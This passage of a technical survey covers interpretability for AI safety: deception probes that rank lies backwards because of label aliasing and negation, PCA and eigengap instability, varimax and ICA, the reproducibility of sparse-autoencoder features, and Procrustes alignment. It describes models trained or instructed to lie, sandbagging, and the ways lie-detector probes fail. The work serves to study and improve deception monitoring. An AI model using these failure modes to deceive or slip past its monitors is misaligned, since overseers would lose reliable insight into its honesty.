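which equals 3.25t for an ally and −1.25t for a rival. The ranking is perfect in one case and perfectly reversed in the other. A probe that reads only the truth has weights (1, 0), and its cosine with (1, 1.5) is 1/√3.25 ≈ 0.55. With activations of (t, a) instead, the score for rivals would be t − t = 0 and the AUROC would be 0.5, even though the first coordinate contains the truth exactly. So a score at chance doesn't show that the information has gone either.

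The evidence for the mixed-fitted probes is incomplete because Jayabahu scored them on rival trials but did not record their scores on held-out ally trials. A probe that had merely learned −a would also have scored 1.000 on rivals. This explanation is unlikely, since such a probe would have fitted half its training data badly and had a negative cosine with the ally-fitted direction, but a separate score for each role would have settled the question.

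### Refitting for every prompt

Perfect aliasing also makes refitted probes unstable. In the example with activations (t, 1.5a), probes with weights (1, 0.6) and (1, 0.7) are only 4° apart, and both are perfect on ally trials. On rival trials the first gives 0.1t and the second gives −0.05t, so the first ranks the rivals perfectly and the second ranks them backwards, which no test on ally trials would reveal.

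Jayabahu found a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B by changing only the wording of the system prompt. Fifteen directives on how to treat rivals ranged from an instruction to consider whether revealing the value was wise to an instruction to lie every time. One probe, fitted on the ally trials of a reference directive and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the rival trials of the other fourteen. Probes refitted on each directive's own ally trials scored between 0.080 and 1.000.

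The largest gap came from one directive, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. How often the model lied did not explain the spread in refitted scores. It lied to rivals at almost the same rate under two directives, 80.3% and 80.5%, but the refitted scores were 0.998 and 0.080. A researcher with only the refitted scores might have concluded that certain wordings reverse the model's representation of truth.

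The activations changed with the wording, but one fixed direction kept ranking the trials correctly, so the frozen probe's scores stayed steady. Freezing is not always better than refitting. When Jayabahu took a mixed-fitted direction from the original game and applied it to a version in which the model has to work out the bit, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. With only the frozen score or only the refitted score, it is hard to tell a change in the probe from a change in the model.

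### What the game leaves open

The most serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so a probe that recovers it may be reading a copy of the prompt rather than anything the model believes. In the harder version, the model must work out the bit from a description of two queues and a rule such as "the bit is 1 if P is holding fewer than Q". For an instructed Gemma model, the mixed-fitted probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying. But this model lied to rivals only 54.5% of the time, and three attempts to train a model by reward to play the harder version failed, so the clearest result in the table has no counterpart in the harder version.

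The comparison between the two kinds of probe is also uneven, because mixed fitting used 700 examples and ally fitting about 350. Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers, so the scores show that a linear probe can recover the bit, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. Mixed fitting requires labelled examples of the model lying, which a team may not have if it has never caught the model in a lie.

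The study does not establish that the model uses the direction that the mixed-fitted probe found. Adding that direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful, even when the added vector was longer than a typical activation. In the instructed Gemma model, the mixed-fitted direction was the better detector but had much less influence on answers than the ally-fitted direction, as with the detecting and steering directions discussed earlier. For rival trials with a true bit of 1, the ally-fitted direction moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93%, compared with 37% to 52% for the mixed-fitted direction. Removing a direction was no more informative, because a fresh probe could still read the bit afterwards.

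### Statements containing "not"

Negation can reverse a probe in the same way, without any deception. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes from layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on affirmative statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. Probes from the middle layers onwards ranked both kinds correctly.

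In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, had explained such failures by a two-dimensional truth subspace. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let π be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Apart from a part that does not depend on truth, the activation is roughly

τ·t_G + τπ·t_P

where t_G is a general truth vector and t_P is a vector whose effect changes sign with polarity. Among affirmative statements, true and false ones therefore differ along t_G + t_P, and among negated ones along t_G − t_P. If a probe learns the first of these vectors, its score on negated statements depends on the dot product

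(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

When t_P is longer than t_G, this is negative and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. The structure is the same as in the game, with polarity in place of the speaker's role and τπ, which equals τ on every affirmative statement, in place of the prescribed answer.

The layer-by-layer results fit this account well. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance lay along each vector. At layer 7 the share was about 0.38 for t_P and 0.1 for t_G. By layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had analysed, both were about 0.33, and after that t_G had the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a permanent feature of how it represents truth. The game showed the opposite order, with the middle layers ranking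 rivals correctly and the last layers reversing them, so deeper layers are not always safer.

Reversing the sign would not help here either, because the reversed probe would fail on affirmative statements. Fitting on both affirmative and negated statements does help. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, while the average of the affirmative and negated directions reached 0.954 on negated statements. Bürger and colleagues' method, as described in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026), learns the general truth direction and a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements, then fits a small classifier on the two scores. On 52 scenarios in which a model lies of its own accord, the method's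 accuracy was 95%, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

Vicidomini also ran an unlabelled SVD on pairs of true and false statements that included both affirmative and negated ones. The leading vector had a cosine of 0.96 with t_P and only 0.16 with t_G. Neither sign makes that vector a truth direction, because the sign that is correct for affirmative statements is wrong for negated ones.

Features other than polarity can also correlate with truth in the fitting data. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether t_G might itself be a combination of other features, which could make the probe fail again on new kinds of text. Bürger agreed that the group could not rule this out, but pointed out that t_G had generalized to new topics, new sentence types and realistic lies.

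### Below-chance scores in deception probes

Two below-chance results from 2026 prompted Jayabahu's study, though Jayabahu explicitly does not claim to explain them. In one, Taufeeque and colleagues trained four models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks and found that deception probes had an average AUROC of 0.376 outside the training domain, with a standard deviation of 0.261. If that is the spread between the four models, the standard error is about 0.13 and the average lies within one standard error of chance, so it is weak evidence of reversal.

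The other comes from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). Its baseline probe learned to tell whether a system prompt had asked Gemma 2 9B to be honest or deceptive. On MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, the probe scored 0.374 on questions about known facts. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. It answers a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, and the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Based on such examples, Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

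That is close to a probe tracking the prescribed answer, but the numbers are less clear than in the game. Reversing the baseline would give an AUROC of 0.626, and a probe trained on prompts about lying under pressure reached 0.697. Across the 2,000 probes compared, the choice of training prompts explained 71% of the variation in AUROC, so a low score for one probe may depend a good deal on how that probe was trained.

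von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested the idea more directly, on probes taken or adapted from earlier work. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a question such as "What is 7+6?" and told it to answer in square brackets. The correct answer then appeared in round brackets, breaking the instruction, and a wrong answer appeared in square ones. A probe that tracks truth should prefer the correct answer, and one that tracks obedience should prefer the wrong one. Eight of the nine probes scored below chance, from 0.032 to 0.393.

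The ninth probe scored 0.956, but it shows that a sign that works once may not work again. Its developers built it from the model's "Yes" and "No" answers to "Are you being deceptive?" and, based on their results, gave it the opposite sign from the one you would expect. The same probe scored 0.000 when von Klinski and colleagues had the model play a character who privately believes something false.

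They then trained a probe on a combination of ordinary true and false statements and questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer. It scored 1.000 on the bracket test. This is mixed fitting, and the perfect score is not surprising because the training data prepared the probe for that test. A harder test used characters such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians, and placed true and false answers under the same character's prompt. The new probe scored 0.976, while an older probe that uses the question "Did you lie?" scored 0.328. In Gemma 4 31B, the older probe scored almost perfectly on the bracket test and two similar tests, but 0.171 on the character test. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that some misleading features remain to be found.

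A reversal can develop within one conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes replaying to a Gemma model a role-play in which an AI comes to describe itself as a god. By the end, true answers to questions about the conversation's subject lay towards the "false" end of the factuality direction. Answers to generic questions hardly moved, so a check on generic facts would have missed the change.

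### Lost, hidden or merely misread

A reversed score is worth comparing with the scores of random directions before interpreting it, as with contrast-consistent search. In a case study of questions where the context conflicts with what a model remembers, *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports that 95% of random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91 at one layer. At two other layers, random directions often scored as low as the fitted probe, whose scores of 0.22 and 0.18 would otherwise suggest clear reversal.

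If a reversed score survives that check, it is evidence against one version of the lost-knowledge explanation, because a score that ranks examples backwards still contains information about the truth. But it isn't evidence that the model represents the truth separately from its answer. A model that discarded the secret bit as soon as it selected its lie would still represent the lie, which in a yes-or-no game is the truth reversed. A probe fitted on both roles can distinguish these cases if it works on both, because role and answer alone would not be enough for it to do so.

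The claim that a model hides the truth is stronger still, because it means that the model has the information and that something about its training or aims keeps it out of view. Jayabahu compared models that had learned to deceive through rewards with models following an instruction. When both models in a pair were always honest with allies and always lied to rivals, both scored 0.000 in all eight pairs. An initial comparison in Llama had seemed to show a difference, with a final-layer score of 0.000 for the reward-trained model and above 0.98 for the instructed one, but the instructed model was also a worse liar.

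Low scores that stay above chance need the same caution. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a probe fitted on other data scored only 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Probes fitted on the target data using only the top 100 principal components scored at least 0.869 on all three of the study's tests. The information was therefore available, but the first probe had learned a direction that did not transfer to sandbagging.

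### Checking the labels before fitting

A team can often tell in advance whether its labels are aliased. Many deception probes learn from pairs of instructions, one honest and one deceptive, in the hope of detecting lies. What matters then is how often the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with the label "the model lied". If both instructions are equally common, and the model lies at rate d_h under the honest one and d_d under the deceptive one, the rate of agreement is

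γ = ½[(1 − d_h) + d_d]

For one Llama model in Jayabahu's game, the rates were 0.118 and 0.688, so γ = ½(0.882 + 0.688) = 0.785. The two labels disagree on about one trial in five, and we can use those trials to tell which label the probe tracks. If a model always obeys, γ = 1 and the labels always agree, so collecting more data can't distinguish them.

By the same formula, a team running such a test needs 25/(1 − γ) trials to expect 25 disagreements, which is 500 trials at γ = 0.95 and 2,500 at γ = 0.99. The calculation requires only the model's answers, not its activations, but Jayabahu found that none of the four most closely related published protocols reported both rates.

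## When only a subspace is determined

When two components have equal variances, PCA determines only the plane they span. If the variances are only close, a little noise can still rotate both components by a large angle. A team that compares first components across two checkpoints may therefore report a 45° rotation even though the model's activations have hardly changed.

### When two variances are close

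Kanavati and colleagues trace this ambiguity to the SVD. If two components share the singular value σ, their part of the decomposition is σUVᵀ, where U and V have two columns each. For any orthogonal 2 × 2 matrix Q,

σ(UQ)(VQ)ᵀ = σUQQᵀVᵀ = σUVᵀ

Exact ties are rare in real data, so software often returns the same pair of vectors every time it runs on the same matrix. Getting the same pair again is not evidence that the data determine those vectors.

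Near-ties are the practical problem. Suppose the true covariance matrix is diag(1.05, 1), so the leading eigenvector is (1, 0), and the estimated matrix has an extra 0.05 in both off-diagonal places. For a disturbance ε, the leading eigenvector turns by an angle θ with

tan 2θ = 2ε / (λ₁ − λ₂)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two variances. Here tan 2θ = 0.1/0.05 = 2, so θ is 32°. If the variances are 2 and 1 instead, tan 2θ = 0.1 and the same disturbance turns the eigenvector by only 3°. An error of 0.05 is ordinary, as it is about the standard error of the covariance between two independent coordinates of variance 1 measured on 400 texts.

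The difference between neighbouring variances is called the eigengap. In 1970 Davis and Kahan proved that it limits how far an eigenvector can turn. Their condition mixes true and estimated eigenvalues, which is awkward to check. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that needs only the gaps in one of the two matrices. If Σ and Σ̂ are symmetric, and θ is the angle between their j-th eigenvectors, then

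sin θ ≤ 2‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁)

where the λ's are the eigenvalues of Σ and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. For the leading eigenvector, only the gap below it counts. In the example the norm is 0.05. With variances of 2 and 1, the bound is 0.1, or 5.7°, about twice the actual angle. With variances of 1.05 and 1, the bound is 2, and since no sine exceeds 1, it allows any angle at all.

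The theorem holds for any two symmetric matrices, so Σ and Σ̂ can also be the covariance matrices of two checkpoints run on the same texts. A team can compute the bound before interpreting any cosine. If the bound is above 1, even a small change in the covariance could have produced a large rotation.

Zobnin found this pattern in two word-vector models trained separately on the Russian Wikipedia. The leading components recurred in the second model, mostly in the same order. The later ones, whose singular values were nearly equal, did not match reliably.

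### Principal angles

When the data determine only a subspace, the natural thing to compare is the subspace. Let the columns of V be perpendicular unit vectors that span the first subspace, and let V̂ do the same for the second. The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on of V̂ᵀV lie between 0 and 1, and the principal angles are

θᵢ = arccos σᵢ

The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between any vector in one and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. Rotating the basis inside either subspace doesn't change these angles.

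Suppose the covariance matrix of one checkpoint is diag(1.01, 1) within some plane, and that of the next has rows (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1). No entry has changed by more than 0.01. The first checkpoint's components are (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the second's are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The cosine between the two first components is 0.71, which looks like a large drift. But

V̂ᵀV = 0.71 × (matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1))

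has both singular values equal to 1, so both principal angles are 0° and the plane has not moved.

Comparing only the first components can also miss a change in the subspace. If the first component stays the same and the second becomes orthogonal to the original subspace, the cosine between first components is 1, but the principal angles are 0° and 90° because one of the subspace's two dimensions has changed.

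Yu and colleagues also bound the principal angles. For the subspace of the first k components,

√(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θₖ) ≤ 2√k ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁)

The bound depends only on the gap between the variances inside the subspace and those outside it, so ties within the subspace do not affect the bound. If the variances are 1.05, 1 and 0.2, an error of norm 0.05 can turn the plane of the first two components by at most 10°, though it can turn the components themselves by 32°. This suggests choosing the subspace's dimension k so that the variances drop sharply after the kth.

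Subspace comparisons also need a chance level. For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the average of cos²θᵢ is k/d. With k = 10 and d = 4,096, this is 0.002, but it rises to 0.2 if the activations occupy only 50 dimensions.

### Factor rotation

Psychologists met the same problem in the 1930s. They wanted to explain scores on many tests by a few underlying abilities, and their model, factor analysis, writes a vector of observations x as

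x = μ + Λf + ε

Here μ is the mean, f holds k unobserved factors that are uncorrelated with variance 1, ε is noise specific to each variable, and the matrix Λ holds the loadings, which describe how strongly each variable depends on each factor. The model implies that the covariance of x is ΛΛᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is the covariance of the noise. Now replace Λ by ΛQ, for any orthogonal Q, and f by Qᵀf:

(ΛQ)(Qᵀf) = Λf

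(ΛQ)(ΛQ)ᵀ = ΛQQᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ

The new factors are also uncorrelated with variance 1, so the fit is exactly as good. If everything is Gaussian, the mean and covariance determine the whole distribution, so no amount of data can single out one Q.

Louis Thurstone, who developed this form of factor analysis, proposed choosing the rotation that gives the loadings a simple structure, in which each variable depends on few factors. Suppose an exam has two language questions with loadings (0.8, 0) and two mathematics questions with loadings (0, 0.8). After a 45° rotation, every loading has magnitude 0.57. Both versions predict the same correlations between questions, but only the first has recognisable factors, one for language and one for mathematics.

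Thurstone rotated by hand. In 1958 Henry Kaiser introduced varimax, which automates the choice. If L is the rotated matrix, with n rows, varimax maximises

v = Σₗ [ (1/n) Σᵢ Lᵢₗ⁴ − ( (1/n) Σᵢ Lᵢₗ² )² ]

The bracket is the variance of the squared entries in column l. It is large when a column has a few big entries and many near zero. In the exam example, v is 0.20 for the simple structure. After the 45° rotation, v is 0 because all the squared loadings are equal.

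Applying varimax to the loadings of a model's activations could pick different factors in two equivalent models. Varimax selects for factors with few large loadings, but each row of the loading matrix is a coordinate of the residual stream, and a rotated copy of the model has different coordinates. Applying varimax to the scores avoids this problem, because the score matrix has one row per text and doesn't change when the model is rotated.

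### What non-Gaussian factors add

If the factors are independent and not Gaussian, the distribution of the data can identify the rotation even though the covariance cannot. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) uses this result to answer statisticians' long-standing objection that varimax merely picks a convenient description, since every rotation fits equally well. The result rests on a theorem Maxwell proved in the nineteenth century, which states that among distributions of independent variables, only the Gaussian looks the same after every rotation.

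Independent component analysis (ICA) is the general method built on this idea. It assumes x = As, where A is an unknown invertible matrix and the sources in s are independent, with at most one of them Gaussian.

1. Whiten the data, which leaves only a rotation unknown.
2. Find the rotation whose axes are as independent as possible. In practice, this often means the axes along which the data look least Gaussian, because a mixture of independent sources looks more Gaussian than the sources do.

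Kanavati and colleagues illustrate the second step with shapes. Two independent sources spread evenly over an interval fill a square. The square has the same variance in every direction, but its edges show which way the axes run. Two Gaussian sources form a round cloud, which has no edges to show the axes.

The scale, sign and order of the sources remain ambiguous. Doubling a source and halving its column of A leaves x the same, as does multiplying both by −1 or reordering the sources and columns together. Comparing two models therefore requires matching their components and aligning the signs, which is much easier than finding an unknown rotation.

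Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax does the work of ICA for one class of factors. Their condition uses the kurtosis of a factor z with mean η,

κ = E(z − η)⁴ / (E(z − η)²)²

which is 3 for a Gaussian and larger for heavier tails. If the factors are independent with κ above 3, the rotation that maximises the expected varimax criterion recovers them up to order and sign. Under further conditions on the noise and the tails, the estimates from PCA followed by varimax converge to the factors as the data grow. Rohe and Zeng also prove that any variable that equals zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, has κ above 3, which explains why Thurstone's search for zeros worked. In 300,000 *New York Times* articles, the principal components showed streaks of points at odd angles, and varimax aligned the streaks with the axes.

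A language-model feature that is active on few tokens would meet the kurtosis condition. Truth in a balanced dataset does not. Coded as +1 or −1 with equal frequency, it has κ = 1. For independent symmetric sources with variance 1 and equal kurtosis, the expected fourth power along a unit combination a is

3 + (κ − 3) Σⱼ aⱼ⁴

a formula that Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, use in their proofs. With κ = 9, a single source scores 9 and an equal mixture of two scores 6, so varimax prefers the source. With κ = 1, the source scores 1 and the mixture 2, so varimax prefers the mixture. Applied to the two coordinates of the truth subspace from the previous section, τ and τπ, it would return one axis for truth among affirmative statements and another for truth among negated ones. ICA methods that reward any departure from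 κ = 3, in either direction, would keep τ and τπ.

Independence is harder to defend for safety features. Harmful prompts are also the ones a model refuses, so harmfulness and refusal are correlated in most datasets. No rotation of whitened data can recover correlated sources exactly.

Varimax also needs enough examples. Han and Zhang show that with k factors of fixed kurtosis above 3, the number required is on the order of k², up to logarithmic terms, and varimax fails below that order. Ten factors might need hundreds of texts, and a thousand something like a million. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) instead finds the rotation one row at a time, under similar assumptions about the factors.

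### Congruence coefficients

Factor analysts often compare factors from two studies using Tucker's congruence coefficient, φ, the cosine similarity between two columns of loadings on the same variables. Lorenzo-Seva and ten Berge (2006), in *Tucker's Congruence Coefficient as a Meaningful Index of Factor Similarity*, asked practitioners to judge how similar pairs of factors were and compared the judgements with φ. Values from 0.85 to 0.94 corresponded to fair similarity, and factors with values above 0.95 could be considered equal.

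These thresholds don't carry over directly to directions in activation space, even though the formula is the same. The practitioners were judging tables of loadings on named variables, and residual-stream coordinates have no names to interpret. The numbers also behave differently in thousands of dimensions.

Sampling noise alone can push the cosine well below 0.85. Let v be a true mean difference, and let T be the variance within each class, summed over all coordinates. With n examples per class, two independent estimates of v have a cosine of about

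‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + 2T/n)

If T is ten times ‖v‖² and n is 50, this is 1/1.4 = 0.71, even though both estimate the same direction. T can easily be that large because it is the sum of the noise from thousands of coordinates.

A high cosine can mislead too. Suppose two vectors share one outlying coordinate of size 10, and their remaining parts, each of length 3, are perpendicular. Their cosine is 100/109 ≈ 0.92, which comes entirely from the shared coordinate. Even a cosine of 0.95 leaves an angle of about 18°. A probe rotated by that angle adds to its score 0.31 times the activation's component along the perpendicular direction it turned toward. If activations vary ten times as much along that direction as along the original, the added term will dominate the scores.

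A threshold for directions should come from the data instead, through the resampling baseline described earlier.

### Several refusal directions

Joad and colleagues computed eleven refusal directions, and the conclusions drawn from them depend heavily on what is compared. By the factor analysts' thresholds, none of the 55 pairs would count as equal, and only four would count as fairly similar. All four pair safety categories, such as hate speech and help with crimes, whose cosine is 0.92. These results seem to support eleven separate mechanisms, though noise may explain some of the low similarity, since a category could have as few as 32 prompts per class.

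The same cosines also determine the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the eleven unit vectors. The leading axis accounts for roughly 60% of the total squared length and the second for about 17%. By the earlier measure of effective dimension, the eleven directions occupy about 2.4 dimensions. The second axis mainly separates refusals of harmful or harmful-sounding requests from refusals of incomplete or unanswerable ones. Each of these two axes has a clearly larger variance than the next, so the eigengap is large enough to compare them individually. The other nine have much smaller variances, some of which are probably too close together for their axes to be compared one by one.

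Joad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many learned features. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features out of 16,384 that best marked refusals. Between 421 and 591 features, depending on the layer, appeared in all eleven lists. They suggest that refusals share a core of features, with a longer tail specific to particular styles.

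Wollschläger and colleagues found families of refusal directions that form "concept cones". A cone contains every positive combination of the vectors that generate it. If every direction in a cone has the same effect, two searches with different starting points could return different vectors from the same unchanged model. The signs of those vectors would still be meaningful, because the opposite of a vector in the cone normally lies outside it.

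Labels remove most of these difficulties. The mean difference for a labeled category, such as hate speech, has no rotational ambiguity, so a team can compare it with the same category's direction at the next checkpoint. A team that extracts a set of perpendicular refusal directions without labels should compare the spans of the sets by principal angles. Saying "the second refusal direction changed" is meaningful only if an eigengap or some other rule determines which direction is second.

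### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each activation h from a small number of vectors in a large dictionary:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

σ makes every entry of z nonnegative, and training keeps most of them at zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. If training rewarded only accurate reconstruction, SAEs would have the same ambiguity as factor analysis, because W_dec Q and Qᵀz give the same ĥ as W_dec and z.

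Sparsity and non-negativity rule out almost every Q. A 45° rotation turns the code (1, 0) into one with two active entries of size 0.71, which raises a penalty on the sum of the sizes from 1 to 1.41. Reversing a feature's sign would make its code negative, but σ never outputs negative values. An orthogonal matrix that keeps every non-negative code non-negative can only reorder the entries. Its own entries must be non-negative, so two perpendicular columns can't both be nonzero in the same row, and each column therefore has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Training usually also fixes the length of each feature's direction at one, which sets the scale.

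This argument is about relabelling one dictionary, so it doesn't show that two training runs will find the same dictionary, and some data allow several. Suppose the activations in a plane are spread evenly around a circle. Three features 120° apart can reconstruct every point, using at most two at a time. Rotating all three by 60° gives the same average error and sparsity, but each new feature has a cosine of only 0.5 with its nearest counterpart.

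In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the features one to one so as to maximise total similarity. A feature counted as shared if the encoder and decoder weights both gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. In Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features, 42% were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000, 30% were. Matches this close are unlikely to be accidental, because the best of 32,000 random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.16. Some of the unmatched features also had clear, accurate descriptions. With nine SAEs instead of two, about 35% of features still appeared in only one.

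Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to a training loss with many local optima. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) propose rotational ambiguity as part of the explanation. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others. They also used a cosine threshold of 0.7, but compared only the decoders. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if in at most 5%. On average, features reappeared in about 75% of the runs. Paulo and Belrose's lower figures are compatible with this result because they used other models, larger dictionaries and a stricter rule.

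The type of SAE makes a large difference. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest entries, while JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

| Type of SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |

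In each pair of rows with similar reconstruction, TopK is less stable, so more accurate reconstruction doesn't fully explain the instability. Longer training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of the features in the main setting were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested their explanation on artificial data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and twenty lay in one shared plane. SAEs recovered the eighty almost every time. The plane was also identifiable, but the individual features in it were not, since a given one reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs.

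The evidence from GPT-2 is less direct. The subspace of unstable features from one seed explained those from another nearly as well as it explained its own. But these subspaces are large, with an effective rank of 59% to 65% of the full width, and a random subspace containing 60% of the dimensions would already capture 60% of the squared length of an average vector. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one seed provides stronger evidence. It worked almost as well in other seeds, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every feature as unstable. Unstable features therefore occupy a recognisable region, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove that every unstable feature comes from a free choice of basis.

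Unstable features contributed much less to reconstruction and next-token prediction, even after accounting for how rarely they fire. Many responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. A safety team still can't dismiss them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, notes that rare and context-specific features vary most between seeds, and a feature for a rare kind of misbehaviour could well be one of these.

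Good reconstruction does not guarantee reproducible features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 5 to 50 million tokens and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was close to the reference at 5 million tokens, but only 2% of features met the strict matching rule, rising to 29% at 50 million. At 5 million, matching by encoder weights and by decoder weights gave the same partner for 67% of features, so such a match is weak evidence that two features are the same. In one matched pair, one feature responded to medical words and the other to mathematical notation and code.

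Even the 29% may be too high. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same index number, which would be very unlikely if the dictionaries had independent starting weights. Shared starting weights would make the dictionaries more alike. Their proof that features converge as the data grow assumes that the best dictionaries all contain the same features, which is the point in doubt.

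Suppose a deception feature appears in an SAE trained on one version of a model and is missing from an SAE trained on the next. Under the strict rule, 70% of features would also go missing between two SAEs trained on the same version of Llama 3 8B, so the comparison needs several seeds for each version. The feature's disappearance is informative only if it recurs across seeds in the old version and not in the new one. To concentrate on features that recur, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the dictionaries from several seeds, kept the most frequently recurring features, and trained a new SAE briefly, starting from those features. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, with far fewer unstable features.

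## Aligning two models with Procrustes rotation

Models from different developers don't share a coordinate system, so the raw cosine between a direction in one and a direction in another has no meaning, even if the models have the same width. Frozen probes fail to transfer for the same reason. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) probes seven video-language models for whether they have seen enough evidence. When applied directly to another model of the same width, these probes had an AUROC of 0.467.

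Before comparing directions, researchers have to estimate the rotation between the two models' activation spaces. They run the same texts, called anchor inputs, through both models and solve the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which means finding the rotation or reflection that best maps one set of activations onto the other.

### Schönemann's solution

Let the rows of A and B be the old and new models' activations, respectively, on the same n anchors in the same order. Assume for now that both models have width d and that each column of A and B has mean zero. Procrustes rotation finds a matrix R that minimises ‖AR − B‖ subject to RᵀR = I, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *A generalized solution of the orthogonal procrustes problem* (Schönemann, 1966) gives a closed-form solution, which has a short derivation in three steps.

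1. Expand the square. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so ‖AR‖ = ‖A‖ and

   ‖AR − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(RᵀAᵀB)

   where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Minimising the error means maximising the last trace.
2. Take the SVD AᵀB = UΣVᵀ, with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The trace becomes

   tr(RᵀUΣVᵀ) = tr(ZΣ) = Σ zᵢᵢσᵢ, with Z = VᵀRᵀU

3. Z is orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries exceeds 1. The sum is largest when Z = I, which gives R = UVᵀ.

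The smallest squared error is then ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2Σσᵢ. A direction in the old model, written as a row vector v, becomes vR in the new one. Probe weights transform the same way because R is orthogonal.

Suppose the activations on four anchors are

A = (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1)

B = (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0), (1, 0)

Then AᵀB has rows (0, 8) and (−2, 0), with singular values 8 and 2. The solution R has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is a quarter-turn anticlockwise. It maps every anchor exactly onto its partner, so the error is 10 + 10 − 2(8 + 2) = 0. R maps the old direction (1, 0) to (0, 1) in the new model. The raw cosine between these two vectors is 0, although they are the same direction after alignment.

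### Anchors that leave a sign open

Now drop the last two anchors. AᵀB has rows (0, 8) and (0, 0), and the singular values are 8 and 0. Two matrices now fit the remaining anchors perfectly:

R = rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), or R = rows (0, 1) and (1, 0)

The first is the quarter-turn and the second is a reflection. Both map the old direction (1, 0) to the same vector, but they map (0, 1) to opposite vectors. If a probe along (0, 1) has an AUROC of a in the new model when mapped by one matrix, it has an AUROC of 1 − a when mapped by the other. The alignment therefore loses the probe's sign, which the old model's labels had fixed.

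This follows from the trace in step 2. When σᵢ = 0, the term zᵢᵢσᵢ is zero for any zᵢᵢ, so the fit doesn't depend on zᵢᵢ. The anchors therefore determine how signs correspond between the two models only along directions in which the anchors vary.

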